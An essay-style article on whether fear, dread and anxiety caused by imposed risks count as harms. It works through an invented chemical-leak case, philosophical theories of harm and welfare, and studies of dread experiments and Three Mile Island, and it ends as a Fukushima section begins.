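# Fear, dread and anxiety as harms of imposed risk

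## What are fear, dread and anxiety, and when is a risk imposed?

People who live near a chemical works, or who learn that a drug they once took had a hidden defect, may spend years afraid of an injury that never happens. Philosophers, judges and economists disagree about whether this suffering is a harm in its own right or a by-product of the danger. They also disagree about whether the people who created the danger owe the sufferers nothing, money, or an end to the dangerous activity. The same dispute now extends to published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe.

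All of this depends on a few ordinary words that people tend to use loosely. An invented case helps to keep them apart.

A plant springs a leak. The company stops it and writes to the 1,000 people who live nearby, telling them that the exposure has given each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal illness, which might take years to appear. None of them had agreed to the risk. Nobody falls ill, but many of the neighbours lose sleep for years, and the worry leads one to sell her house at a loss and another to pay for scans he can barely afford.

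A 1 in 1,000 chance of death for each of 1,000 neighbours means one expected death. If the risks are independent, the chance that everyone survives is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the neighbourhood was lucky, but not remarkably so.

### Imposing a risk

A person imposes a risk on someone else by exposing them to a chance of harm without their agreement. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines it more broadly, as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else, whether or not they consent. But the paper's own examples show that consent matters a good deal to the people exposed to the risk. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the tyres. The cars injured none of the protesters, but one had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose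 mother complained: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In March 2020 janitors in San Francisco protested that their contractors had sent them, without warning, to clean offices that people with the coronavirus had been using. A janitor at Citigroup in a similar position did not catch the virus, but said that she would have stayed away from her shift had she known.

A risk can be imposed unintentionally. The company did not mean its plant to leak, but it still imposed a risk in the sense used in Oberdiek's *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), which covers both inadvertent and deliberate cases. Intention may still affect how bad the act is. Throwing a brick off a tall building at somebody seems worse than throwing it off without checking whether anyone is below, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007).

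An act can impose a risk without being wrong. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that one of its residents will die on the road. If every resident could veto every such risk, nobody could drive or do many other things that people do, so some impositions must be acceptable. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for telling which ones are, and one open question is whether the fear an act causes should help decide.

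The word "risk" also has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five, including the probability of an unwanted event and the event's expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. In the leak, the risk to each neighbour as a probability is 1 in 1,000, while the risk to the neighbourhood as an expectation value is one death.

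Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, distinguish subjective probabilities, which measure how confident a particular person is, from objective ones, which theorists usually read as frequencies in some class of similar cases. The company's figure is presumably a frequency, meaning that about one in every 1,000 people with that exposure dies. But a neighbour who is seventy and has weak lungs also belongs to other classes with other frequencies, and no settled method exists for choosing the right one. Her own belief about her chances is separate from these frequencies, and it keeps her awake whatever they are.

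A pure risk is an imposed risk that never turns into the harm risked. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote about such cases in the 1980s, and the leak is one of them, since nobody falls ill. Some writers use a stricter definition. Oberdiek calls a risk pure only if it also causes no fear or disruption, and he counts emotional distress as a material harm. In the stock example of a strictly pure risk, a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun does not fire, and you never find out. By the stricter definition, the leak stopped being a pure risk on the morning the letters arrived. The difference is easy to miss and can mislead readers, because a philosopher who argues that pure risks do no harm may be using the definition that already excludes risks that frighten people.

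### Three kinds of distress

Psychologists who study decisions often don't distinguish between fear, anxiety and dread. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) gives the three as examples of a single type of reaction, and the differences matter little for its purposes. They matter more for moral and legal purposes, because a frightened person's complaint depends on what she was afraid of, how sure of it she was and how long the fear lasted.

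Fear is an unpleasant emotion directed at a particular perceived danger. A neighbour, for example, may fear the illness that the company described to her. The danger need not be real. Someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous may be terrified of the one in her garden, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison.

Anxiety is unease about a possible harm whose nature, timing or likelihood is uncertain. Suppose the company had written only that there had been "an incident" and that tests were under way. The neighbours would have had nothing definite to fear, but they might well have felt worse, worrying about the water, then their children's health, then the value of their houses. Further news could then have ended their anxiety or turned it into fear by giving it a definite object.

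Dread is the distress of waiting for something bad that one expects or cannot rule out. The waiting distinguishes it from fear. Fear of an oncoming car is over in seconds, but when an illness may take twenty years to appear, there is no particular day on which the waiting can stop. People can dread events they are certain of, such as an operation whose date and time they know. They can also dread unlikely ones, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 may be enough because it is not zero.

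These states often occur together. A neighbour may fear the illness, dread her next scan, and feel anxious about a cough that probably means nothing.

In research on how people perceive risks, "dread" has a technical meaning. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, Peters and Slovic found in 1996 that the psychological dimensions of risk reduce to two factors. One is how new or unknown a hazard seems. The other, called dread, combines a perceived lack of control and a perceived potential for catastrophe with actual feelings of dread. A score on the dread factor describes how people rate a hazard, not how many of them are distressed by it.

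### Feelings now and feelings later

*Risk as Feelings* is best known for distinguishing anticipatory from anticipated emotions, a distinction that applies to fear, dread and anxiety alike. Anticipatory emotions are immediate, visceral reactions to a risk, which people feel while the outcome is still open. Anticipated emotions are those a person expects to feel once the outcome is known, such as disappointment or regret. Earlier theories of choice dealt almost entirely with anticipated emotions. In those theories, a decision-maker predicts how she would feel about each possible outcome, weights each prediction by how likely the outcome is, and adds the result to the other pros and cons. She makes these predictions by reasoning, and can do so calmly.

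A neighbour deciding whether to move away expects that she will never forgive herself if she stays and falls ill. That self-reproach is an anticipated emotion, because she predicts it but does not yet feel it. She also feels her chest tighten as she reads the letter for the tenth time, and this is an anticipatory emotion. If it becomes clear years later that nobody will fall ill, she will never have suffered the self-reproach, but she will still have suffered the tightness in her chest.

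This is why only anticipatory emotions count as suffering caused by the risk itself. Emotions that would have followed the illness drop out of the story along with the illness. (A person may picture her future remorse so vividly that the picture upsets her. In that case the upset is something she feels now, and it belongs with the anticipatory emotions.)

### The chance, the fear and what people do about it

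In the case of the plant, the leak created the chance of illness and the letter caused the fear. If the company had said nothing, every neighbour would have had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of illness but slept soundly. If it had misread a gauge and sent the same letter when there was no leak, it would have caused the same sleepless nights without any chance of illness.

Even when people fear a real risk, their fear does not rise steadily with its probability. Loewenstein and colleagues review experiments in which volunteers sat through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. The experimenters told them how likely the shock was, and measured heart rate and skin conductance as signs of anxiety. Volunteers who expected a stronger shock showed more arousal, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern in 1999 when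 they asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a brief but painful shock, the amount rose only from $7 to $10. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear may respond more to the possibility of something bad than to its probability.

It is hard to say how far these findings apply to the neighbours. Sweating through a countdown is very different from sleeping poorly for years, and the researchers do not claim that probability has no effect on fear. But the experiments give a reason not to use the size of a chance as a measure of the fear it causes. If they are any guide, a leak that gave each neighbour a tenth of the chance, 1 in 10,000, would still have caused more than a tenth of the distress.

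The things people do out of fear are separate from the fear itself and have their own harms and benefits. Selling a house at a loss costs money, whether or not the seller feels better afterwards. An early scan might save a life. Fear can also make people avoid something that would protect them. In 1966 Leventhal and Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer, designed to cause high, medium or low levels of fear. The visitors in the high-fear group were less willing than the others to have an X-ray, although they cut down more on smoking. A badly frightened neighbour might similarly keep putting off a test that could reassure her. People can also take the same steps without fear, as when a calm neighbour sells his house because he expects other buyers to be afraid and prices to fall.

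### Harming and wronging

On the most common account, an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. This differs from comparing her condition before and after the act. If a doctor slows a patient's disease, the patient may still be sicker this year than last, but the doctor has not harmed her, because she would have been even sicker without treatment.

The natural comparison for the neighbours is with a world in which the plant never leaked. In that world they would be just as healthy, but they would sleep better. Some philosophers doubt that distress counts as a harm when nothing else happens. If it does, it is an experiential harm, meaning a harm that consists in how a person's life feels to them. The money lost on the house is a more familiar kind of harm.

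The answer also depends on which act is being assessed. Once the leak had happened, the alternative to the letter was silence. Compared with silence, the letter caused the neighbours to lose sleep, but it also gave them the chance to see a doctor in time. The leak contributed to the lost sleep too, since without it there would have been no reason to send the letter.

The account leaves open what it means to be worse off. One popular answer defines harm as a setback to a person's interests, but Placani and Broadhead note that critics think this explains one unclear concept with another. Harm is even harder to measure than to define. Placani and Broadhead ask how anyone could measure psychological harms, or work out how many headaches equal a severed spine.

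To wrong someone is to fail to treat her as she is owed, so that she in particular has grounds for complaint. People can harm someone without wronging her. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from an older bakery makes its owner poorer, but most people would say that he has not wronged the owner. It also seems possible to wrong someone without harming her. The usual evidence is the roulette case, in which the sleeper loses nothing and never feels afraid, but few people would say that her friend has treated her acceptably.

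Philosophers disagree about what makes imposing a risk wrong. Maheshwari and Nyholm locate the wrong in domination, which is one person's unchecked power to decide what another can safely do. They also discuss several rival views. Rahul Kumar appeals to what people may legitimately expect of one another, for instance that drivers will keep the danger within acceptable limits. Oberdiek appeals to autonomy. He argues that a risk can take away a safe option even if no harm follows, just as a trap on a path takaway the option of walking there safely whether or not anyone steps in it. None of these explanations requires the victim to be afraid, or even to know about the risk.

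The neighbours therefore have two possible complaints against the company, and one may be valid without the other. The first is that it put them in danger without asking, which even a neighbour who threw the letter away unread could say. The second is that it made their lives miserable, which is open only to those who were miserable. If the leak followed from years of skipped maintenance, the complaint about danger is easy to justify. If it followed from an earthquake that nobody could have foreseen, the company may have wronged no one, even though the neighbours were just as distressed.

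## Is a frightened person harmed if nothing else happens?

The neighbour who says that the leak made her life miserable assumes that such misery is a harm and that the leak caused it. Most of the philosophers who have examined these assumptions were trying to answer a different question, which is why a driver who races through a crowd and happens to hit nobody seems to have done wrong. Treating the risk itself as a harm would explain this. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two versions of this idea.

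Maheshwari rejects what she calls the Constitutive Claim, that being at risk in itself makes a person worse off, whatever comes of the risk and whether or not the person ever finds out about it. She accepts the Contingent Claim, that a risk harms people only through its effects, such as fear and anxiety, but she thinks this claim explains only a narrow range of cases.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

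The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein defended the Constitutive Claim in 2003 by appealing to people's preferences. In her example, the owner of a plane neglects to repair its engine and flies it with passengers on board. The passengers would prefer to be in a safer plane. Finkelstein holds that their lives go worse as long as this preference is unmet, even if the plane lands normally.

Maheshwari objects that almost everything people do puts somebody at some slight risk, so if frustrating a preference to be free of risk is enough for harm, people harm one another constantly. Finkelstein could reply that only preferences about serious risks count, such as a preference not to face a 50% chance of dying. But the passenger, like the neighbour with weak lungs, belongs to several classes with different frequencies. In Maheshwari's invented figures, the death rate is 50% among people who fly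 in defective planes and 5% among people who fly on Thursdays. The same flight would therefore harm her under one description but not the other, whereas an ordinary injury, such as a stab in the leg, hurts however anyone describes it. The appeal to preferences also leaves out a newborn baby on the plane, who has no preferences about risk.

Oberdiek compares risks to traps, which take away safe options, but the comparison has a different problem. Maheshwari imagines traps outside a front door that work one time in 2, one time in 20 and one time in 200. Oberdiek thinks the mere possibility of getting caught removes the option of stepping there. All three traps should therefore reduce the householder's autonomy by the same amount, although the one that works half the time is plainly the worst.

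Joseph Bowen (2022) raised a difficulty for every version of the Constitutive Claim. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance, and both get the shock. If the shock is 100 units of harm, and each risk is a further harm equal to 100 times its probability, then the first victim has suffered 150 units and the second 125. Yet they seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein had suggested that the shock, if it occurs, absorbs the harm of the risk. Bowen sees no principled reason why it should, and points out the awkward result that the same shock would then leave the first victim only 50 units worse off than if she had escaped it, but the second 75 units worse off.

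This difficulty does not arise with fear. If one victim spent an hour dreading the shock while the other read a magazine, the first suffered more, because her hour was bad whether or not the shock came. This is a good reason to look for the harm in what a risk does to people's minds rather than in the probability.

### What distress can explain

Maheshwari illustrates the Contingent Claim with a reckless driver who comes straight at you. You notice in time and jump clear. He hasn't touched you, but he has frightened you badly, and that is bad for you. If you had been walking along blindfolded and never knew, you would have felt nothing, but he would still seem to have wronged you. Distress therefore explains only some cases.

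Oberdiek takes much the same view of fear. He argues that causing fear always requires justification, but that this cannot explain what is wrong with risks nobody notices. Bowen makes the point with the roulette case. If the housemate confesses the next morning, the sleeper may be terrified, buy a lock, stay with friends or move out. Bowen accepts that all this might harm her, but these harms come after the trigger-pull and might never have happened, so he looks elsewhere for what made pulling the trigger wrong.

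Adriana Placani (2017) also argues for a harm that doesn't depend on distress. In her view, deliberately exposing someone to a risk without their consent can set back their interest in dignity, because it fails to respect them as an agent. An oblivious victim is harmed in this way as much as a terrified one. Bowen replies that this gets the explanation backwards, because exposing people to risk is disrespectful only if they already have a claim against it. Placani's argument would do little to help the neighbours in any case, since it covers deliberate impositions and nobody meant the plant to leak.

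Maheshwari, Oberdiek and Bowen all accept that fear can harm the person who feels it. They deny only that fear is the general reason why it is wrong to put people in danger.

Maheshwari adds one restriction. Suppose the reckless driver had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting you, but you thought it was 1 in 2. Your terror may owe more to your mistake than to the risk, and if so, she argues, the risk itself did not harm you. She may be right about the risk, but that does not excuse the driver. You would not have been afraid at all if he had driven sensibly, so his driving left you worse off even if the true size of the chance had nothing to do with your fear.

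### Fear and theories of welfare

Whether fear makes a life go worse depends on what makes a life go well. *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington 2019) compares the main theories of well-being using a story about three women. Ava, Bao and Carol each have a heart scan on their thirtieth birthday. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and she is told her heart is healthy. Carol learns, correctly, that her heart is healthy. They live outwardly identical lives until their fortieth birthday, when all three die in a car accident.

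Ava and Bao were very lucky to survive ten years with a 30% risk of death each year, as the chance of doing so is about 3% (0.7 to the power of 10). Herington used a heart defect as his example, rather than a danger imposed by someone else, because people who disapprove of an act may mistake their disapproval for a judgement about the victim's welfare. He concludes that Ava's life was worse than Carol's but that Bao's was not.

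Hedonism gives the simplest support for this conclusion, because it holds that a person's welfare consists in how pleasant or unpleasant her experiences are. Ava spent ten years with the thought of sudden death, while Bao and Carol had the same untroubled experiences. According to The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a classical utilitarian would agree about Bao, because on that view a frustrated desire harms a person only if she feels the frustration. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, thought the "pain of anticipation" a "peculiar evil", which Herington takes to mean that it may be as bad as the loss people are waiting for.

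One might object that people pay to be frightened by horror films and theme park rides. Herington answers that this fear is superficial and brief, and that the danger is simulated or small. People do not pay to spend years waiting to die.

Hedonists also have to decide what fear takes away. For Herington, feeling secure is a positive state of calm assurance. Daemen (2022), in *Being Sure and Living Well*, replies that the lost toddler's feeling on finding her parents is relief, and that emotional security is simply the absence of fear. The disagreement matters for a neighbour who has gone numb. She is no longer afraid, so by Daemen's definition she has her emotional security back, but she has not recovered the ease she had before the letter.

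Desire theories measure welfare by whether people get what they want. Bowen argues that these theories do not support Finkelstein, even though nearly everyone wants to be safe, because welfare depends on what people want for its own sake. A skier may want snow so that he can ski, but if it snows and he never gets to ski, the snow has done him no good. Similarly, people want to be safe because they do not want to be injured. If they are never injured, being at risk has not deprived them of anything they wanted for its own sake.

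On a desire theory, fear can itself be a harm. People rely partly on fear to avoid injury, but most also want, for its own sake, not to lie awake in dread. They would still want this if they were fully informed. Herington argues that a person who knew in advance that a danger would come to nothing would have no reason to want protection from it. She would still have every reason to want to be spared ten years of worrying about it. The exception is someone who would rather be afraid than oblivious, perhaps because she thinks a good parent ought to worry. A desire theory implies that fear harms her less than the same fear harms a neighbour without that preference, but a hedonist would disagree.

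Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If the list includes freedom from suffering, severe fear is bad in itself. Even if it doesn't, fear can still harm people by damaging other things that are on it. The most developed argument of this kind, in John's *Security, Knowledge and Well-being* (2011), concerns planning. John denies that security is valuable because it frees people from fear. As Herington reports the argument, risks to people's vital needs harm them by undermining their ability to make reasonable plans.

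Herington replies that planning depends on what people believe about their safety. Bao, who thinks she is healthy, can reasonably begin a ten-year project, and she turns out to have the ten years. A real person in Ava's position would probably not begin one, given a 3% chance of finishing it. That would be a real loss, though not strictly one caused by fear. Herington mentions an undocumented migrant who takes anxiety medication and feels calm but still believes he may lose his job and his home. Similar medication could help Ava sleep, but starting a ten-year project would still not be sensible for her.

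All three kinds of theory can therefore count Ava's distress as a harm, though for different reasons. Bao's case is harder, and Herington thinks none of the theories shows that the danger alone made her life worse.

### When is fear more than a passing hurt?

A hedonist has to count every moment of fear as a harm, including the jolt of a slammed door. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) examined the principle that the state may use coercion to prevent harm. If every unpleasant feeling were a harm, this principle would permit the state to interfere with almost anything. Feinberg therefore distinguished harms, which set back a person's interests, from passing hurts, which do not.

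A person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Feinberg's essay *Harm and Self-Interest* gives the example of a football fan who longs for his team to win but has no money on the match. If the team loses, he may be miserable all evening. But his "loss" is only his disappointment, and Feinberg does not think this is harm.

Feinberg recognises two kinds of interest that fear might set back. Welfare interests are interests in the things a person needs whatever her goals are, such as health, a sufficient income and emotional stability. Ulterior interests are interests in long-term goals, such as raising a family, writing a book or building a dream house.

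Brief fear usually hurts a person without harming her. A neighbour who reads a letter about a local hazard, feels sick for an hour and then goes back to her gardening has been hurt in this sense. Another who has not slept properly for three years, snaps at her children and makes mistakes at work has been harmed, because she has lost some of her health and much of her emotional stability. There is no natural line between the two cases. The difference depends on how long the fear lasts, how intense it is and whether she can put it out of her mind when she needs to. Surveys and clinical studies are needed to find out how often people's fear of a hazard becomes that bad.

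But how long fear lasts does not always determine whether it harms someone. Suppose a violinist opens the letter an hour before an audition she has trained ten years for. Her hands shake and she plays badly, so an hour of fear has set back one of her main goals. A stoical neighbour, by contrast, may be mildly worried for months without it affecting anything he cares about.

The choice between Feinberg's approach and hedonism matters most when many people are each slightly afraid. If the letter gives each of 1,000 neighbours one bad afternoon, a hedonist adds up the afternoons and may find a large harm. On Feinberg's approach there may be no harm to add up, because no neighbour has suffered a setback to her interests.

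Feinberg also requires that a setback to someone's interests be wrongful to count as "harm" in the sense that matters for coercion. Cohen (2018) explains this requirement in *Harm*, while defending a version of the account. Feinberg's example is a person so frail that a sneeze can blow him over. He suffers when somebody sneezes near him, but he can't ask the government to stop other people from sneezing. Someone who is terrified by the sight of ordinary chimney smoke may be in a similar position.

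This requirement is useful for deciding when the state may interfere, but less so for describing what has happened to people. In Feinberg's narrower sense, the neighbours' sleepless years would not count as harms if an unforeseeable earthquake had caused the leak, so it is clearer to distinguish harming from wronging.

### If the company had kept quiet

If fear is the harm, the company seems to have harmed many people by being honest about the leak, and it would have harmed no one by hiding it, although the danger would have been just as great. Robert Nozick's case of victims who take bribes to keep silent relies on the same difference between the danger and the fear.

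This would be a serious problem for anyone who thought fear was the only thing wrong with imposing risks, but it is a much smaller one for the view that fear is one harm among others. An anaesthetic stops a patient from feeling the surgeon's knife, but nobody concludes from this that pain is harmless. If the company had said nothing, the neighbours would not have been afraid, but they would still have had a complaint that it put them in danger without asking them.

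Not sending the letter might also have led to a death. If regular check-ups would catch half of the fatal cases in time, the letter reduces the expected number of deaths among the 1,000 neighbours from one to a half. It is debatable whether preventing half an expected death is worth years of bad sleep for several hundred people, but a company that counts only the bad sleep leaves out the main reason for sending the letter.

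Daemen offers a further reply by distinguishing three parts of security: the fact that a person will keep some good, her belief that she will keep it, and her freedom from fear about it. A person is fully secure only if she has all three. A worker is not fully secure if her boss is about to renew her contract but she doesn't know this and worries about losing her job. The neighbour who sleeps soundly because nobody has told her about the leak is not fully secure either, because she has the belief and the calm without the fact. Hiding the leak from her would therefore give her only part of what people want when they want to be safe.

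How much this helps is open to dispute. Daemen starts from an objective theory of welfare, on which having a friend is better than falsely believing you have one. Herington would say that if the danger never materialises, the life of the neighbour who didn't know about it has gone as well as a safe person's.

The remaining difficult case is one in which the information is useless. If the illness has no treatment, check-ups cannot detect it and the exposure is over, telling people they were exposed will make many of them wretched and save nobody. If nobody would change any plans either, silence does seem better for their welfare, and the argument for telling them has to rest on something else, such as a right to know what others have done to them. Accepting this is less strange than denying that years of dread are bad for people.

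### Compared with whom?

The concealment problem also shows that whether a frightened person is harmed can depend on whom we compare her with. Ava is worse off than Carol, who is safe, but it is unclear whether she is worse off than Bao, who is in the same danger and does not know it.

Ava, the frightened woman in Herington's story, is harmed. All three women live equally long and make the same choices, so Bao lost nothing by not knowing about the risk, while Ava's knowledge only distressed her. If experience is all that counts, Ava is exactly as much worse off than Bao as she is than Carol.

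Suppose Ava's diagnosis also gives her access to a treatment that cuts her risk from 30% a year to 10%. Her chance of living ten more years rises from about 3% to about 35%, while Bao's doesn't change. Most people would now choose Ava's prospects over Bao's, despite her fear, though they would still prefer Carol's to either. Ava is worse off than someone who is safe, but much better off than someone who is in danger without knowing it.

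This is more complicated in hindsight, after the accident. If both women live to forty anyway, the treatment made no difference to how long Ava lived, and she had the fear for nothing. Herington thinks it is reasonable to judge lives by their prospects before the outcome, but he is asking how well each life went once it was over.

The company that caused the fear might try to exploit this by saying that the proper comparison is with a neighbour who faced the same danger but never opened the letter, and that she would have been fine. Cohen discusses a related difficulty he calls the baseline problem. If Sue is drowning and a man in a boat turns away, whether he sets back her interests seems to depend on whether the baseline is her being in the water or safe on land.

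For the leak, the best answer is that the right comparison depends on which act is being assessed. A neighbour who doesn't know about the leak is the right comparison for assessing the letter. The company cannot use that comparison to assess the leak itself, because the leak has already happened in it.

Some philosophers avoid choosing a comparison. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* distinguishes a comparative account, on which a person suffers a harm if she is worse off, from a non-comparative account, on which she suffers a harm if she is badly off, and a hybrid account, on which either is enough. A woman who lies awake in terror every night is badly off regardless of the comparison, so on the non-comparative and hybrid accounts she suffers a harm even if the alternative would have been worse. A comparison is still needed to show harm in milder cases, such as that of a healthy and prosperous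 neighbour with a nagging worry, who is not badly off by most people's standards.

### Fear that protects

In Maheshwari's example of the reckless driver, the fright may have made you jump out of the way. *The Paradox of Our Safety Addiction* (The American Interest, 2018) quotes the early Christian writer Tertullian, who thought that "Fear is the foundation of safety" because concern for safety leads people to deliberate and plan. If a few seconds of fear saved your life, it seems perverse to call them a harm.

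The apparent paradox comes from failing to distinguish the effect of the driving from the effect of the fear. Once the car was coming at you, you were far better off frightened than not. But if the driver had been careful, you would have had no fright and needed no protection, so his driving left you worse off, even though the fear it caused saved you.

Something can be bad in one respect without being bad overall. Cohen notes that the pain of a good workout can add to a person's well-being. A painful injection still hurts even when it is well worth having. Protective fear is similarly bad in one respect, though the protection may outweigh this many times over.

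Sometimes the benefit outweighs all the harm, including the original danger. Suppose that a neighbour has a scan only because the letter frightened her, and that the scan finds an unrelated tumour early enough to cure it. She would have died if the plant had never leaked. On a comparative account that looks at her life as a whole, the leak saved her and so did not harm her. That conclusion is surprising but probably correct, though her two years of dread were still unpleasant. The company may still have wronged her, since it exposed her to the risk without her agreement and knew nothing about the tumour.

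Cases like hers don't show that fear generally does more good than harm. Fear protects people when there is something they can do, and most of the neighbours' dread was about an exposure that was already over. A calm neighbour who reads the letter and books a check-up gets the same medical benefit as a terrified one. Some people might not book one without a little fear, but too much can put them off, as the most alarming films about smoking did at the state fair.

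### What people give up because they are afraid

Fear harms people partly through what it makes them do. Maheshwari notes that people afraid of a risk may take difficult or expensive steps to avoid it. The sleeper in Bowen's roulette case may pay for a lock or leave her home. Besides the house sold at a loss and the expensive scans, the leak might lead the neighbours to give up less visible plans, such as having a second child or opening a shop in the town.

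Even someone who thinks feelings are never harms can accept that these losses are. Money and a home are welfare interests in Feinberg's sense, and a family or a business is an ulterior interest. The losses can also last longer than the fear. If the company announces after five years that its first measurements were wrong and nobody was ever in danger, the neighbours can stop worrying that day, but the woman who sold her house does not get it back.

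Adding these costs to the distress can overstate the harm. Suppose the woman sold her house for $20,000 less than it had been worth and has slept perfectly since the move. Her harm is the fear she had before the sale, the $20,000 and the trouble of moving. It does not include the years of fear she would have had if she had stayed, because she in effect paid $20,000 to avoid them. If she is still too afraid to sleep after the move, the lost money and the continuing fear both count.

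She chose to sell, but the leak had left her to choose between living in a house that frightened her and taking a financial loss. Before the leak, she faced neither. The company could still object that nobody forced her to sell, and that objection is stronger when the precaution is out of proportion to the danger. Buying a lock after a housemate has pointed a revolver at you is sensible. Emigrating because of a 1 in 1,000 chance of illness from an exposure that has already ended is much harder to defend, because moving would not reduce the risk. The loss is real in both cases, but the emigrant's complaint against the company is weaker.

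These losses need not be proportional to the fear. A neighbour who reads the letter, packs that morning and settles happily in another town may have been frightened for only a few hours, but she has still lost her home, her friends on the street and perhaps her job. If we measured the leak's effect on people only by how afraid they were, we would conclude that it had barely affected her.

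## How much do people suffer from knowing they are in danger?

Only evidence can show how often fear is a harm in Feinberg's sense and not just a passing hurt. Psychologists and epidemiologists have looked for this evidence in laboratories, near damaged nuclear reactors, and among islanders who wrongly believed a missile was coming. Their figures vary widely, partly because they counted different things as suffering.

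### Choosing more pain to end the wait

Berns and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, gave electric shocks to the feet of 32 volunteers lying in a brain scanner. Before each shock, the volunteers learned how strong it would be and how long they had to wait, up to 27 seconds. Later they chose between options, for example waiting three seconds for a shock at 90% of the highest voltage they could tolerate or waiting 27 seconds for one at 60%. Nine of the 32 hated waiting so much that they took the stronger shock to get it over with.

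While they waited with no choice to make, these nine "extreme dreaders" also differed from the milder dreaders in how fast activity rose in brain areas that respond to pain. This suggests that the waiting itself was unpleasant for them.

*Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* reports a later experiment in which 26 of 33 participants preferred to have the same painful shock sooner, and would accept more pain to bring it forward. The longer the delay, the more they wanted to avoid it, but beyond a certain point further delay made little difference. The same was true when people imagined painful dental appointments.

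The researchers explain this by supposing that dread grows exponentially as the pain approaches, and that people deciding when to have the pain consider the total dread they will feel while waiting. In a simplified version, the dread felt t days beforehand is A × e^(−kt), where A is the dread at the last moment and k is how quickly dread weakens the further away the pain is. The total over a wait of T days is (A/k) × (1 − e^(−kT)). If k is 0.1, a 10-day wait produces 63% of the maximum possible total and a 30-day wait produces 95%, so putting off the dentist for another month after that adds less than 5% of the maximum.

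This calculation applies poorly to the neighbours of the leaking plant, because a model of waiting for a known event can't be used to estimate how bad twenty years of open-ended waiting would be. Unlike the neighbours, the volunteers had also agreed to the shocks.

*Social discounting of pain* notes that some researchers use "dread" for a feeling and others for the choice to have pain sooner. The two can differ, since a person might take the early shock just to get on with her day. But the nine volunteers accepted extra pain to avoid less than half a minute of waiting, which is hard to explain if the waiting didn't bother them.

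### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. *The Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Fabrikant, 1982) gives the government's preliminary estimate of about one extra fatal cancer among the more than two million people living within 50 miles. About 325,000 of them would ordinarily die of cancer. The expected number of deaths from the invented leak was also one, but among 1,000 people.

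The residents could not have known this at the time. Officials in Washington mistook a radiation reading taken above the reactor's stack for one taken outside the plant, and called for everyone within 20 miles to leave. The state governor refused to act without better proof, but he advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. The press also discussed a possible hydrogen explosion, which experts later ruled out. About 144,000 people left home for around a week.

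A presidential commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident's main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress. The stress was worst among people living within five miles, families with preschool children, and workers at the plant. The earliest survey results fit this conclusion, but later results were less consistent. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* (Oe, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2021), a review of 35 studies, reports that Dohrenwend and colleagues found residents scored better on a scale of demoralisation two months after the accident than one month after.

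Evelyn Bromet and her colleagues followed one group for much longer (Dew and Bromet, 1993, *Predictors of temporal patterns of psychiatric distress during 10 years*). They began with 267 women who lived within ten miles of the plant and had given birth in the fifteen months before the accident. Interviewers visited the women four times between 9 and 42 months after it. In March 1989, on the tenth anniversary, 110 of them returned a postal questionnaire. Each time, the women rated how much symptoms of depression, anxiety and hostility troubled them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

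The 109 women with complete answers fell into two groups. Seventy-one had low scores throughout, similar to those of women in ordinary communities. The other 38 had high scores nine months after the accident, improved over the next few years, then got worse in 1985, when the plant's undamaged reactor restarted, and again at the anniversary. At their worst, their scores were more than one standard deviation above the average for women in general, which the researchers treated as clinically significant.

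So for about a third of these mothers, the distress was neither trivial nor short-lived. But the researchers had chosen mothers of very young children, one of the groups the commission thought worst affected, so they were not typical residents.

It is also uncertain how much of their distress was fear. The scale included hostility, and the women had reason to be angry. The clean-up dragged on, the plant occasionally leaked, and opponents of the restart lost a legal battle that ended in the Supreme Court. A mother who scored high in 1985 may have been afraid of the reactor, angry that it was running again, or both.

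Comparison groups help account for the distress some of these women would have felt anyway. Bromet's team also studied women near a nuclear plant in western Pennsylvania that had not had an accident. But between one and two and a half years after Three Mile Island, the comparison women became more distressed too, because their husbands were losing their jobs. Simply subtracting one group's score from the other's would have made the accident's effect appear to be fading, when part of the change came from layoffs at the other end of the state.

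*A Comparative Analysis of Two Community Stressors' Long-Term Mental Health Effects* (Dew, Bromet and Schulberg, 1987) compared women who lived near the nuclear accident with demographically similar women who lived through the layoffs. Symptoms rose by similar amounts in both groups in the year after each event, and were still raised two to three and a half years later. On this measure, living near a reactor that had injured nobody was about as bad for women's mental health as living through mass unemployment.

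### Fukushima

The harm from fear is much harder to separate from other harms at Fukushima. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and several of its buildings then exploded. More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes, many of them for years. Some had lost relatives to the tsunami. Where they resettled, evacuees often faced hostility from people who thought of them as contaminated.

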